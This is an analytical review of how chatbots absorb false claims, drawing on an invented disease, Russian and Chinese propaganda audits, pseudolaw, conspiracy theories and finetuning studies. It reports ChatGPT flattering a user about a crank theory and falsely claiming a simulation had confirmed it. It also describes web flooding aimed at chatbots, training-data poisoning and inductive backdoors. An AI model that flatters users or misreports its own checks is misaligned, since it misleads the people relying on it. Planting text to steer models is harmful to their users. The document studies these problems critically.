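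The case is weak evidence about the effect of elaborate coherence. One team wrote all four texts, so they count as a single report in the witness model, and four short texts hardly amount to a system of mutually supporting claims. Osmanovic Thunström put the disease's name on different kinds of site to make it look credible, but we cannot tell whether this helped without a comparable invented disease described on only one page. The case suggests that a few pages can be enough to mislead a model when nothing contradicts them.

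### A journal article and its retraction

In November 2024, the disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients at a hospital in India who had dark circles around their eyes. It described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint.

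The article also contained data that could seem to support the claim. Patients with mild darkening reported an average of 3.1 hours of screen time, compared with 5.3 hours for moderate and 6.6 for severe darkening. But the study had no control group, and a link between screens and dark circles would not establish a separate disease, since it could have many causes, such as lack of sleep. Because the invented disease had a plausible cause, some real data was likely to fit it.

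Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made chatbots treat bixonimania as more real, because a peer-reviewed journal had mentioned it. That is plausible, but new models and search systems also came out during this period, so a change in the answers would not show that the article caused it.

The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026. According to the notice (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*), the article contained three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and the editors no longer had confidence in the work. The authors disagreed with the decision.

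The *Nature* report came out a week later, and several chatbots began to give corrected answers after that. By then, the report and the retraction notice were available through search, and the preprint server took down both preprints. Retrieval is again the most likely explanation for the quick change, but we can't tell whether the chatbots corrected their answers because of what the new pages said or because the old ones became harder to find.

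### False advice in clinical language

The preprints looked like medical research, which may have made chatbots more willing to accept them. Mahmud Omar and co-authors tested the effect of medical language on a much larger scale in a study that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement by the New York hospital group where some of them work, describes three types of text:

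1. Real hospital discharge notes, to each of which doctors had added one false recommendation. One note advised patients with a bleeding, inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.
2. Common health myths from the discussion site Reddit.
3. 300 short clinical scenarios that doctors had written for the study.

In about 3.4 million runs, the researchers asked 20 models to identify any false medical information. (The announcement mentions only nine models and over a million prompts.) With neutral prompts, the models accepted the false claim in nearly a third of cases overall. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the figure was close to half for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts. Larger models generally did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less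 than 25%.

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes the difference between discharge notes and Reddit posts to how authoritative the source looks. But the texts also contained different claims. Reddit myths circulate widely, so a model may have read corrections of them in training, whereas nobody had corrected the advice the doctors invented. Models also rarely accepted the false claims in the doctors' 300 scenarios, although these were clinical texts too. Perhaps the false advice in the discharge notes was harder to catch because it was one line among many true ones about the same patient. A better test of style would present the same false claim in a discharge note and in a Reddit post.

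The researchers also reworded the prompts to include ten kinds of bad argument. Models were more likely to accept a claim when the prompt included an appeal to authority or a slippery-slope argument, which warns that one step will lead to disaster. But an appeal to popularity reduced acceptance to about one case in eight. This is surprising because Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a table in the prompt made models prefer its answer. The difference may be that a statement that many people believe something is recognizable as a familiar fallacy, while a repeated table is not. Omar's team supplied all the text in the prompt, so their results don't show whether a chatbot would have found or learned these claims by itself.

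### The Pravda network and NewsGuard's audit

The Pravda network is a much larger case, with many pages that agree with one another. A report by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes 150 domains in dozens of languages, aimed at 49 countries; its text is available in the AI Incident Database. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the network only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. By the witness model's standard, its articles provide no support beyond what those sources provide.

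The sites attract few human readers. The Decoder reports fewer than 1,000 visits a day for one of them. The American Sunlight Project therefore suspected that their purpose was to influence chatbots, a tactic it calls LLM grooming. In March 2025, NewsGuard published an audit that tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. Gizmodo reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%. Seven of the chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources.

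Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a very different result a month later. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each from Manchester and from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, but only four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim.

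Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims as repeated even when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. This way of counting could explain much of the gap. Obscurity explains less of it, since their own 13 prompts included five from NewsGuard and five equally specific ones that closely matched Pravda stories. Only the other three concerned broad claims that the press had widely debunked.

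The two audits also covered different chatbots. NewsGuard's ten included smaller services, such as You.com and Inflection's Pi, which may have had weaker safeguards. By the time of the other audit, the companies had also had a month to respond to NewsGuard's report. In a quick test that UTS, an Australian university, described in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checks. Those fact-checks may exist partly because of the attention NewsGuard's audit attracted.

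The smaller study's 416 answers come from 104 combinations of prompt, chatbot and city, each repeated four times. For three of the four chatbots, repeats of a prompt gave different verdicts on the false claim in only 3 to 4% of cases, so the repeats added little information and the study is less precise than its number of answers suggests. The fourth, Gemini, varied more and also supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. The study's main limit is that it used only 13 prompts.

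### The absence of other sources

Alyukov and colleagues think that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because of data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to the researchers' own specific prompts, on topics such as alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The three broad prompts produced none. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, citations should have appeared for all kinds of prompt.

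This is good evidence that contrary text matters, but it doesn't show that the network has no effect. When a chatbot searches for an obscure claim, it finds Pravda's page both because others have written nothing and because Pravda has written something. Flooding the web should work best on such topics. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material regardless of what Western media cover, so it doesn't appear to target the gaps. Their argument is about the network's strategy, though, and a network that republishes everything will fill some gaps by accident. Lawfare describes a similar process in which false stories spread across fringe sites until AI systems pick them up, even if nobody was aiming at chatbots.

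A chatbot that finds only a partisan source can still treat it with suspicion. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation. The rest presented Pravda's version as one of several conflicting reports, which gives a network of copies too much credit.

### Audits in 2026

Later audits found that chatbots usually rejected false claims from state propaganda. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran that had begun to spread since December 2025. For each story, the chatbots answered a neutral question and a question that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*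 (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the story about three quarters of the time. They also left false stories entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did.

NPR required a response to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. A response with both good and bad parts counted as a failure. For example, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine, so the false story appeared to have an independent source. Meta AI did mention in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, but it did not notice the forgery.

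Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report another NewsGuard audit, which put the same ten pro-China claims to 11 AI tools in two languages. The main audits compare as follows:

| Audit | Chatbots | False claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 from the Pravda network | Repeated in 33.55% of answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 prompts on claims that Pravda spread | Supported in 5% |
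| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 | 15 from Russia, China and Iran | Debunked in about 75% |
| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | 11 | 10 pro-China claims | Repeated in 24% (English) and 33% (Mandarin) |

These figures don't establish a trend, because the claims, chatbots and definitions all changed. A chatbot can also fail to debunk a claim without believing it. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to answer.

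The comparison between English and Mandarin is more useful because the claims stayed the same while the available sources changed. NewsGuard attributes the higher Mandarin rate to the sources available in that language. But a model's training may also make it answer differently in different languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

NPR also describes a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich. It found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which supports the explanation of Alyukov and colleagues. But a chatbot might repeat a false claim because many false pages agree, or because it has no reliable page to compare them with. An analysis would need to vary the two conditions independently to tell which matters more.

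### Training data or search results

Most of the evidence on Pravda concerns retrieval. Chatbots linked to its articles, and many of the test stories were too recent for the models to have learned in training. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots' overall rate of repeating false claims in NewsGuard's tests doubled in the year to August 2025. During that year, companies gave chatbots access to the web, where they can find false pages as well as true ones. But companies also made chatbots decline fewer questions, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong.

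Pravda has nevertheless entered material that developers use for training. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site and found 37 articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Slocum and colleagues used about as many documents to implant a single false claim by finetuning, but Pravda's articles cover many subjects, and 40,000 pages would make up only 0.002% of a monthly Common Crawl release, which contains about 2 billion items.

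The articles' presence in this archive did not prove that a model had learned them, because developers filter their data. DFRLab's test model, Llama 3.1 405B, had a training cutoff of December 2023, before Pravda produced most of its content, so the researchers tried older propaganda. They gave the model the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and it completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive contained nearly 10,000 of its pages.

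The RT result shows that the model memorised the text, not that it believed the claims. Repetition of the text in archived copies may have helped the model memorise it, but one example is not enough to show this.

Whether planted text reaches a model can also depend on technical details. Glassbridge, a network of websites that distribute Chinese state media, loads its articles with JavaScript. Common Crawl's program doesn't run JavaScript, so its copies of the pages that DFRLab checked were missing the article text. Some press releases on the same sites didn't have this problem, and Llama could reproduce one about a Chinese documentary nearly word for word.

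### How the number of pages could matter

None of these audits varied how many Pravda pages agreed on a claim while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show whether that agreement makes a chatbot more likely to accept the claim. A large number of pages could still matter earlier, by making a search more likely to find at least one of them.

Suppose that each of the network's 150 domains has a 1% chance of getting a page into the few results that a chatbot reads. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one page gets in is

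1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 78%

compared with 1% for a single site. Real chances are not independent, because search engines may remove near-copies or rank the whole network low, so the advantage could be much smaller. But even a chatbot that counts copies correctly would see the claim more often. If several copies get into the results, a chatbot that counts them separately would also become too confident, as many models did in tests with supplied documents.

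The network can also reach chatbots through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda domains among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. A chatbot that retrieves one of those Wikipedia articles may treat it as a second source for a claim whose only support is the link to Pravda.

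Researchers could separate these effects with a private search engine. They could fill it with a fixed set of pages and a varying number of copies of a false article, then record the search results and the chatbot's answers. Once one copy had appeared in the results, any effect of further copies would come from the agreement between them rather than from the false claim being present.

### Whether published corrections change answers

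Publishing a correction on the web does not reliably correct a chatbot, though it should help if the main problem is a lack of contrary text. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims and fake content before and after it published its own articles on them. It began the tests in February 2026 and found 39 major errors in five months. Chatbots gave false answers both before and after publication.

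The 39 errors are a count rather than a rate, so they can't show how much the articles helped. A search may miss a correction, or return it alongside many pages that repeat the claim. If the question is about a fake image, the chatbot may also fail to connect the image with an article about it. To measure the effect of corrections, a researcher would compare error rates on the same claims before and after the corrections were published, and on similar uncorrected claims over the same period. Without the second group, changes in the chatbots could look like an effect of the articles.

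Corrections may work better through training. According to NPR, Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data. This fits the idea that a model needs contrary text to reject a claim. But this route takes time, because a new fact-check can only influence models trained after its publication.

Companies can also change an answer directly. After NPR told Microsoft which questions had produced false summaries in its Bing search engine, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Google has also updated some responses. A better answer to a well-publicised question is therefore weak evidence that the model now believes something different. The same applies to chatbots that stopped describing bixonimania as real after the *Nature* report. To find out whether a model had learned about the disease in training, a researcher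 could turn off its web access, describe the symptoms without naming the disease, and see whether the model still diagnosed bixonimania.

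## Pseudolaw, crank science, conspiracy theories and fiction in the training data

The web held only a few short texts about bixonimania, and for a while nothing contradicted them. The literatures of pseudolaw, conspiracy theories and crank science are much larger, and models have been trained on them for years, along with critics' replies. Chatbots now usually reject the best-known of these theories when asked about them. A model that gave coherence no undue weight would reject them, but so might one that gave it far too much weight, if it had been trained on enough criticism of them.

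### Pseudolaw in Meads v. Meads

When Dennis Meads's wife sought a divorce in the Court of Queen's Bench in Alberta, Canada, she asked for a judge to manage the case. Meads responded with documents that rejected the court's authority over him. The judgment on her request, *Meads v. Meads* (2012), could have been very short, but as Slaw's *Stumped by “Organized Pseudolegal Commercial Argument”?* points out, Associate Chief Justice John Rooke wrote 736 paragraphs, in which he classified and refuted a family of pseudolegal doctrines. *After the Hammer* (Netolitzky, 2019) explains that Rooke drew on more than a decade of Canadian judgments, on American research and on the court's own encounters with people like Meads.

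Rooke called the doctrines Organized Pseudolegal Commercial Arguments. They are commercial because "gurus" sell them. According to a later Alberta judgment quoted on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024), the gurus' promises include free money, immunity from income tax and unlimited use of a car.

Pseudolaw has its own vocabulary. Someone at the wheel of a car is "travelling", because "driving" supposedly means commercial transport. A name in capital letters refers to a "strawman", a second legal person that the government has secretly created for each citizen. Meads thought that his had $100 billion in a public treasury account. The doctrines also support one another, because each answers an objection to the rest:

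| Objection | Doctrine that answers it |
|---|---|
| The law applies to everyone in Alberta | Laws are contracts, and bind only people who have agreed to them |
| The court papers have his name on them | The name in capitals belongs to the strawman |
| Somebody still has to pay what he owes | The strawman's treasury account can pay it |
| Judges reject these arguments | Judges are hiding the truth, or the litigant made a mistake in the paperwork |

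These connections make the system more coherent by BonJour's third criterion. A believer can also use the last row to explain any defeat, so the system remains coherent even though courts have consistently rejected it.

Later judges often relied on Rooke's analysis. ABlawg's *What has Meads v Meads wrought?* (2013), written seven months after the judgment, already discusses eight other cases, from five provinces and the Tax Court of Canada. When judges follow Rooke, their agreement with him is not fully independent evidence that his legal reasoning is correct. But pseudolaw also predicts that a litigant who files the right documents will escape a debt or a charge, and every new case tests that prediction. If the court enforces the debt, that is new evidence against the doctrine, even if the judge copied the reasons from Rooke.

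### Chatbots and pseudolegal claims

There is little direct evidence of how chatbots answer pseudolegal questions. Opper, a company that compares models, asked several of them whether the police should arrest a sovereign citizen (a common name for followers of pseudolaw) who claims to be travelling rather than driving. Grok 4.20's answer was that the claim is a debunked myth with no legal validity. Another model's answer was against an immediate arrest but recommended explaining the driver's legal obligations and issuing citations.

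This is only one question, and an easy one, because the term "sovereign citizen" is used mostly by critics. A believer would be more likely to ask how to word an affidavit so that the strawman's account pays the mortgage. To find out whether models give pseudolaw too much credence, a researcher would need to ask in both believers' and critics' vocabulary and compare the answers.

ScienceBlog's *Pseudolaw And AI Threaten Courts With Illusions Of Meaning* reports that litigants have used language models to write pseudolegal documents and to prepare submissions during hearings. An announcement by the University of South Australia (UniSA, 2025) describes research by its legal scholar Joe McIntyre on the rapid growth of pseudolaw in Australia, where people have used it to contest speeding tickets and have accused judges of treason. TechSpot describes a wider rise in AI-written filings by Americans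 without lawyers, but most of those filings don't involve pseudolaw.

A pseudolegal filing from a chatbot is weak evidence about what the model believes. The user may have asked for that document, and a model, like a novelist, can write in a style without accepting the doctrine. McIntyre argues, in an article abstract reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Pseudolaw and GenAI* (2025), that pseudolaw rests on mistaking the form of legal argument for its substance, and that generative AI creates a similar illusion of meaning. A chatbot can strengthen this illusion by removing the spelling mistakes and gaps that used to make pseudolegal filings easy to recognise, but the filings remain as ineffective as before.

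### Conspiracy theories from TruthfulQA to recent audits

Early language models often repeated conspiracy theories. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. When they asked GPT-3 who really caused 9/11, it answered that the US government did. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, although they did better on ordinary trivia questions of a similar form.

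Lin and her co-authors attributed this to the training objective, since a model that predicts what people write better also predicts their misconceptions better. The question's wording may also have contributed. People who ask who "really" caused 9/11 often reject the official account, so a model continuing such a text may give the answer its likely author would give. This explanation would fit the persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues and would not require GPT-3 to have a settled view about 9/11.

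Chatbots had improved a great deal by November 2024, when FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked seven of them about nine conspiracy theories for *Just Asking Questions* (2025). The researchers posed as a casually curious user. Some questions were neutral, while others assumed the theory was true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" The chatbots countered the theory with facts in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones, and avoided taking a position in 14% and 18% respectively. Perhaps a leading question makes a conspiracy theory easier for chatbots to recognise.

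Some answers neither rebutted a theory with facts nor endorsed it. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly on politics. Grok's "Fun Mode", by contrast, joked about whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election and declined to give an answer. It also directed users who asked about 9/11 to websites that promote the theory that the attacks were an inside job.

The assassination of John F. Kennedy stood out because all the chatbots described the theories about it at length and often presented them alongside the official account as if they were equally credible. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute this partly to unresolved questions about the event. Official inquiries have disagreed: the Warren Commission concluded that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone, while a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that there had probably been a conspiracy. The chatbots'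 answers may reflect that disagreement, or sixty years of books by people who believe the theories.

Newer chatbots have more trouble with false claims in the news. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, on ten false claims that were spreading in January 2026. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. This result can't be compared directly with the 2024 audit, because the claims were different and NewsGuard counted repetitions rather than rebuttals. But recent claims are plausibly harder for chatbots to reject, since fewer people have had time to write against them.

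Hurricane Milton is an apparent exception. A month after it struck Florida in October 2024, chatbots consistently rejected the theory that Democrats had created it, even though they could not have learned a rebuttal of that particular claim in training. But some had access to the web, and all of them could have learned from older texts that nobody can steer a hurricane.

The Conversation's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) describes a test in which five chatbots were each asked 50 questions and about half the answers were wrong. One question asked which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer, and a chatbot that accepts this premise will send patients to clinics that can't. The questions also covered nutrition and athletic performance, so the error rate isn't specific to crank medicine.

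*Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) tested models for a general tendency to believe in conspiracies, with questionnaires that psychologists use to measure it in people. The models partly agreed with the statements, and prompts could easily make them agree more. Agreeing is sometimes reasonable, though, because these questionnaires often include general claims, such as that politicians hide their motives.

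Conspiracy theories are also often less coherent than pseudolaw. *ConspirED* (2025) is a collection of conspiracy articles labeled with traits from the CONSPIR scheme, the first of which is contradictory ideas. A writer may believe both that a virus is harmless and that it is a deadly weapon, because either would mean the authorities are lying. If a model rejects that writer's theory, it may be because of the contradiction, in which case the rejection would not show how the model treats a theory without one.

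### What usual rejection leaves open

A chatbot can reject a theory even if it has given far too much weight to the texts that support it. Suppose a chatbot starts at even odds on a pseudolegal doctrine. The pseudolegal texts add 4 to its log-odds, although they should add nothing, and contrary texts subtract 9. Its credence is then 0.7%. It would have been 0.01% if the chatbot had given the pseudolegal texts no weight, but the chatbot would reject the doctrine in both cases if asked.

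The difference would appear only for a doctrine that few people had written against. If contrary texts subtracted just 2, the model's credence would be 88% instead of 12%. Auditing a model on famous theories is a poor way to look for excess belief, because those theories are famous partly for having been refuted so often.

Debunking text may be one cause of the rejections. *Meads v. Meads*, one of the most-read judgments in Canada in 2012, contains a great deal of pseudolegal vocabulary, but only in the course of refuting pseudolegal arguments. Several Reddit forums about sovereign citizens exist mainly to document and mock them. A model that learns the word "strawman" from such texts also learns what critics think of it. Real training data thus provides the contrast that Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents lacked.

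Most text that contradicts pseudolaw never mentions it. Driving manuals, insurance forms and reports of traffic cases all assume that drivers need a licence. If models simply favour the more common of two systems, as Krestnikov's small models did, such text would be enough for them to reject pseudolaw. But the same preference would lead them to the wrong answer on any subject where believers in a false theory write more than everyone else.

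Finally, developers may have trained models to reject these theories. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect this because chatbots were especially disapproving of racist theories, which would embarrass a company most. This evidence is indirect, since the models could also have learned that disapproval from the great deal people have written against those theories. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports a more informative experiment, which compared models before and after training that made them warmer. Their error rate rose by 8.4 percentage points on TruthfulQA and by 5.2 points on a test of conspiracy theories and disinformation. Training meant to change the models' manner also made them more willing to go along with falsehoods.

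Whether a model argues for or against a conspiracy theory also depends on its instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had nearly 4,000 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. On average, participants' belief rose when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell when it argued against it. So models that normally reject conspiracy theories can still make a convincing case for them. A model can reject a theory and still retain it, just as the arithmetic models computed both a true and a false answer.

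To separate these causes, researchers could train copies of a model on the same pseudolegal texts and vary the rest of the corpus. One corpus would add only unrelated text, a second would add ordinary law that never mentions pseudolaw, and a third would also add refutations. The researchers could then measure each model's credence in the pseudolegal doctrines before it is trained to act as a chatbot. If the first model accepted the doctrines, that alone would not show excess belief, because it would have had no reason to doubt them. The important comparison would be between pseudolegal corpora of equal size, one internally consistent and the other not.

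### Fiction and invented legal systems

Rooke compared pseudolegal schemes to the plot of a dark fantasy novel. Novels also contain large systems of claims that are consistent with one another but false. Some include laws, such as the decree in the Harry Potter books that restricts magic by minors. A good model should be able to explain what the decree forbids without treating it as real law.

The philosopher David Lewis suggested that when we say Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, we leave out a phrase such as "in the stories". Much of the text about fiction makes this qualification explicit. Encyclopedias call Holmes a fictional detective, reviews discuss the author's choices, and bookshops classify the book as a novel. The story itself also has signs of fiction, such as dialogue and a narrator who knows what people are thinking. A model can therefore learn that claims in this sort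 of text do not carry over to newspapers or medical records.

Pseudolegal texts have few of these cues. The writers usually mean what they say, and they imitate affidavits and statutes, which a model has good reason to treat as reliable. Only outsiders write "according to sovereign citizens", the equivalent of "in the stories". Crank physics similarly uses equations and the layout of a journal article. Cues such as odd punctuation in names help only if other texts show that documents with them are unreliable.

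Some evidence suggests that models can reason within a supposition. In 2023, Jiaxuan Li, Lang Yu and Allyson Ettinger tested five models on sentences such as one about what families would feed their cats if cats were vegetarians. The models consistently favoured continuations that fitted the supposition over those that fitted the real world. For most of them, however, this seemed to depend largely on associations between words, since "vegetarian" makes "carrots" more likely whether or not a model has understood the sentence. Slocum and colleagues' role-play training, which left models' ordinary answers unchanged, is better evidence that models can keep a supposition separate from their beliefs.

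In 2023 Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme wrote simple artificial statutes that GPT-3 could not have seen in training. GPT-3 did badly even on straightforward questions about them. It failed to apply the rules, but this doesn't show that it confused the invented law with real law. Current models are much better at following long chains of rules, so the result is weak evidence about them.

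A single test could measure both abilities. Researchers could invent a country whose constitution contains a pseudolegal rule, that a law binds only those who have signed it, and ask whether Anna, who lives there and has signed nothing, must pay income tax. The right answer is no. They could then ask the same question with Anna living in Alberta, where the right answer is yes. A model that answered both correctly would have used the doctrine without letting it affect what it believes about Canada. If it did worse when the rule came in a pseudolegal affidavit than when it came in a novel, a likely reason would be that the affidavit lacks the cues that mark a novel as fiction.

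### Models trained only on old texts

A corpus that ends in a particular year is coherent in a different way, since it contains none of the later discoveries that overturned parts of it. Telling a current model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove what it learned about later years (Varnum et al., 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*), so researchers who want to study such a corpus have to train a new model.

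In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries. To turn it into a chatbot without teaching it modern ideas, they trained it on answers made almost entirely of words from a historical source passage.

They tested the cutoff by measuring how improbable the model found short descriptions of historical events:

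surprise = −log₂ P(description and year) / length in bytes

TypewriterLM's average surprise was 1.24 for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on texts from before 1931, showed a similar rise after its own cutoff, while a modern Llama model's surprise stayed fairly level over the same period. Some of the rise may come from vocabulary, since descriptions of recent events contain words that nobody used in 1913.

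The model's expectations follow its corpus, but its knowledge is shallow. The better of the two chatbot versions could give the correct year and some further detail for only 6.2% of events before the cutoff. The corpus also contained some facts from after the cutoff. For example, the model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably because a library had catalogued a long-running series of reports under 1882, the year the series began.

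The corpus of 1913 had plenty of external support, including scientific papers and court records, yet a reasonable person who had read only that would have been surprised by the First World War. The model's surprise is therefore not excess belief. A more relevant test would use questions that the experts of 1913 agreed on but got wrong, such as whether continents move. Researchers could compare the model's confidence with the strength of the evidence at the time, then put the modern evidence in its prompt to see how readily it changes its answer.

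De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, came closer to testing belief in a discarded theory. He finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on astronomy from before Copernicus, including works by Aristotle and Ptolemy in which the Sun and planets circle the Earth. He then had the model complete sentences written in an old-fashioned style, such as one about why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and another language model classified the results:

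| | Before finetuning | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Explains things in premodern terms, such as celestial spheres | 35.2% | 65.4% |
| Clearly puts the Earth at the centre | 8.2% | 15.9% |
| Clearly has the Earth move | 21.4% | 2.7% |

The model's language changed much more than its support for the old theory. About 24% of completions in premodern terms put the Earth at the centre, both before and after finetuning. De Bernardis concludes that finetuning mainly made the model write in a premodern way more often, without changing what it claims when it does. This is only partly right, because the share of premodern completions in which the Earth moves fell from 12.7% to 2.2%, with ambiguous text replacing most of them. Even so, one completion explained in period prose that the Sun seems to circle the zodiac because the Earth moves.

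A model trained on crank literature that starts to sound like a believer may have learned the style more than the doctrine. The experiment used unfinished sentences in an archaic style, so it can't show how the model would answer if asked in plain modern English whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

De Bernardis also trained very small models on a corpus from which he had tried to remove every mention of a moving Earth. They still sometimes wrote that the Earth moves, in 5.7% of completions after training on the old astronomy. But most of their output was barely coherent, so these sentences are more likely chance combinations of words than discoveries.

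### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century outlook

Finetuning a model on a small set of outdated facts can change how it answers questions on other subjects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Jan Betley and co-authors finetuned GPT-4.1 to name birds, using 208 names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use. Afterwards the model often behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century. For example, it mentioned the electric telegraph when asked about recent inventions.

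None of the training examples mentioned telegraphs. The model already had a connected picture of the period from pretraining, and the bird names were apparently enough to make it answer as if it were still that period. A reader could also infer from such names that a text comes from the 1830s. The mistake is to conclude that it is now the 1830s. Betley and co-authors found a much weaker effect in open models. But many other datasets also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found 6,575 of them through an automated search.

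Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that when a model is finetuned on old bird names, adding examples with current names can make it much more likely to answer with a nineteenth-century outlook. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and receives an old name. On general questions from Michael, only 8.1% of the answers had a nineteenth-century outlook. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which users called James or Alice receive current names, the figure rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for other users.

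Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the contrast to associate the old names with Michael. Without it, the model can treat the names as simply the way to answer questions about birds.

Refutations of pseudolaw might similarly train a model to reject the doctrines in its ordinary answers while making it easier for the model to learn which users and documents the doctrines are associated with. A chatbot could then correctly tell a journalist that the strawman does not exist, but help someone who writes like a sovereign citizen to claim the strawman's supposed money. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is another reason to ask chatbots about pseudolaw in the believers' own vocabulary.

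### A theory built in one conversation

A language model can help develop a crank theory that isn't in its training data. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it, and together they developed a theory called chronoarithmics, in which numbers change over time. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed the conversation in the *New York Times* that August.

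ChatGPT told Brooks that the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments, and that a simulation had confirmed this. It urged him to warn the authorities. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether any of it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

In the witness model, those 50 answers count for very little because they came from one model reading the same conversation, including its own earlier praise. The simulation would have been external support if it had really tested the theory on working encryption, but Brooks had only ChatGPT's account of it. Each new application made the theory more elaborate and better connected but added no evidence from outside the conversation.

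Brooks eventually described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. That helped him see that it was false. Hill and Freedman also gave parts of the original conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 and let them continue it. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started, so Gemini's answer to Brooks doesn't show that it was better at judging the theory.

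The difference therefore seems to depend more on what a model had read than on which model it was. Brooks gave Gemini a summary and asked for a judgment, while a model that took over the conversation received many pages in which the theory was already treated as established. But those pages also contained an enthusiastic user and a chatbot that had always agreed with him, and a model may keep agreeing without being persuaded by the theory. Warmer models have been found to make more errors, which suggests that this tendency could explain a good deal of the difference.

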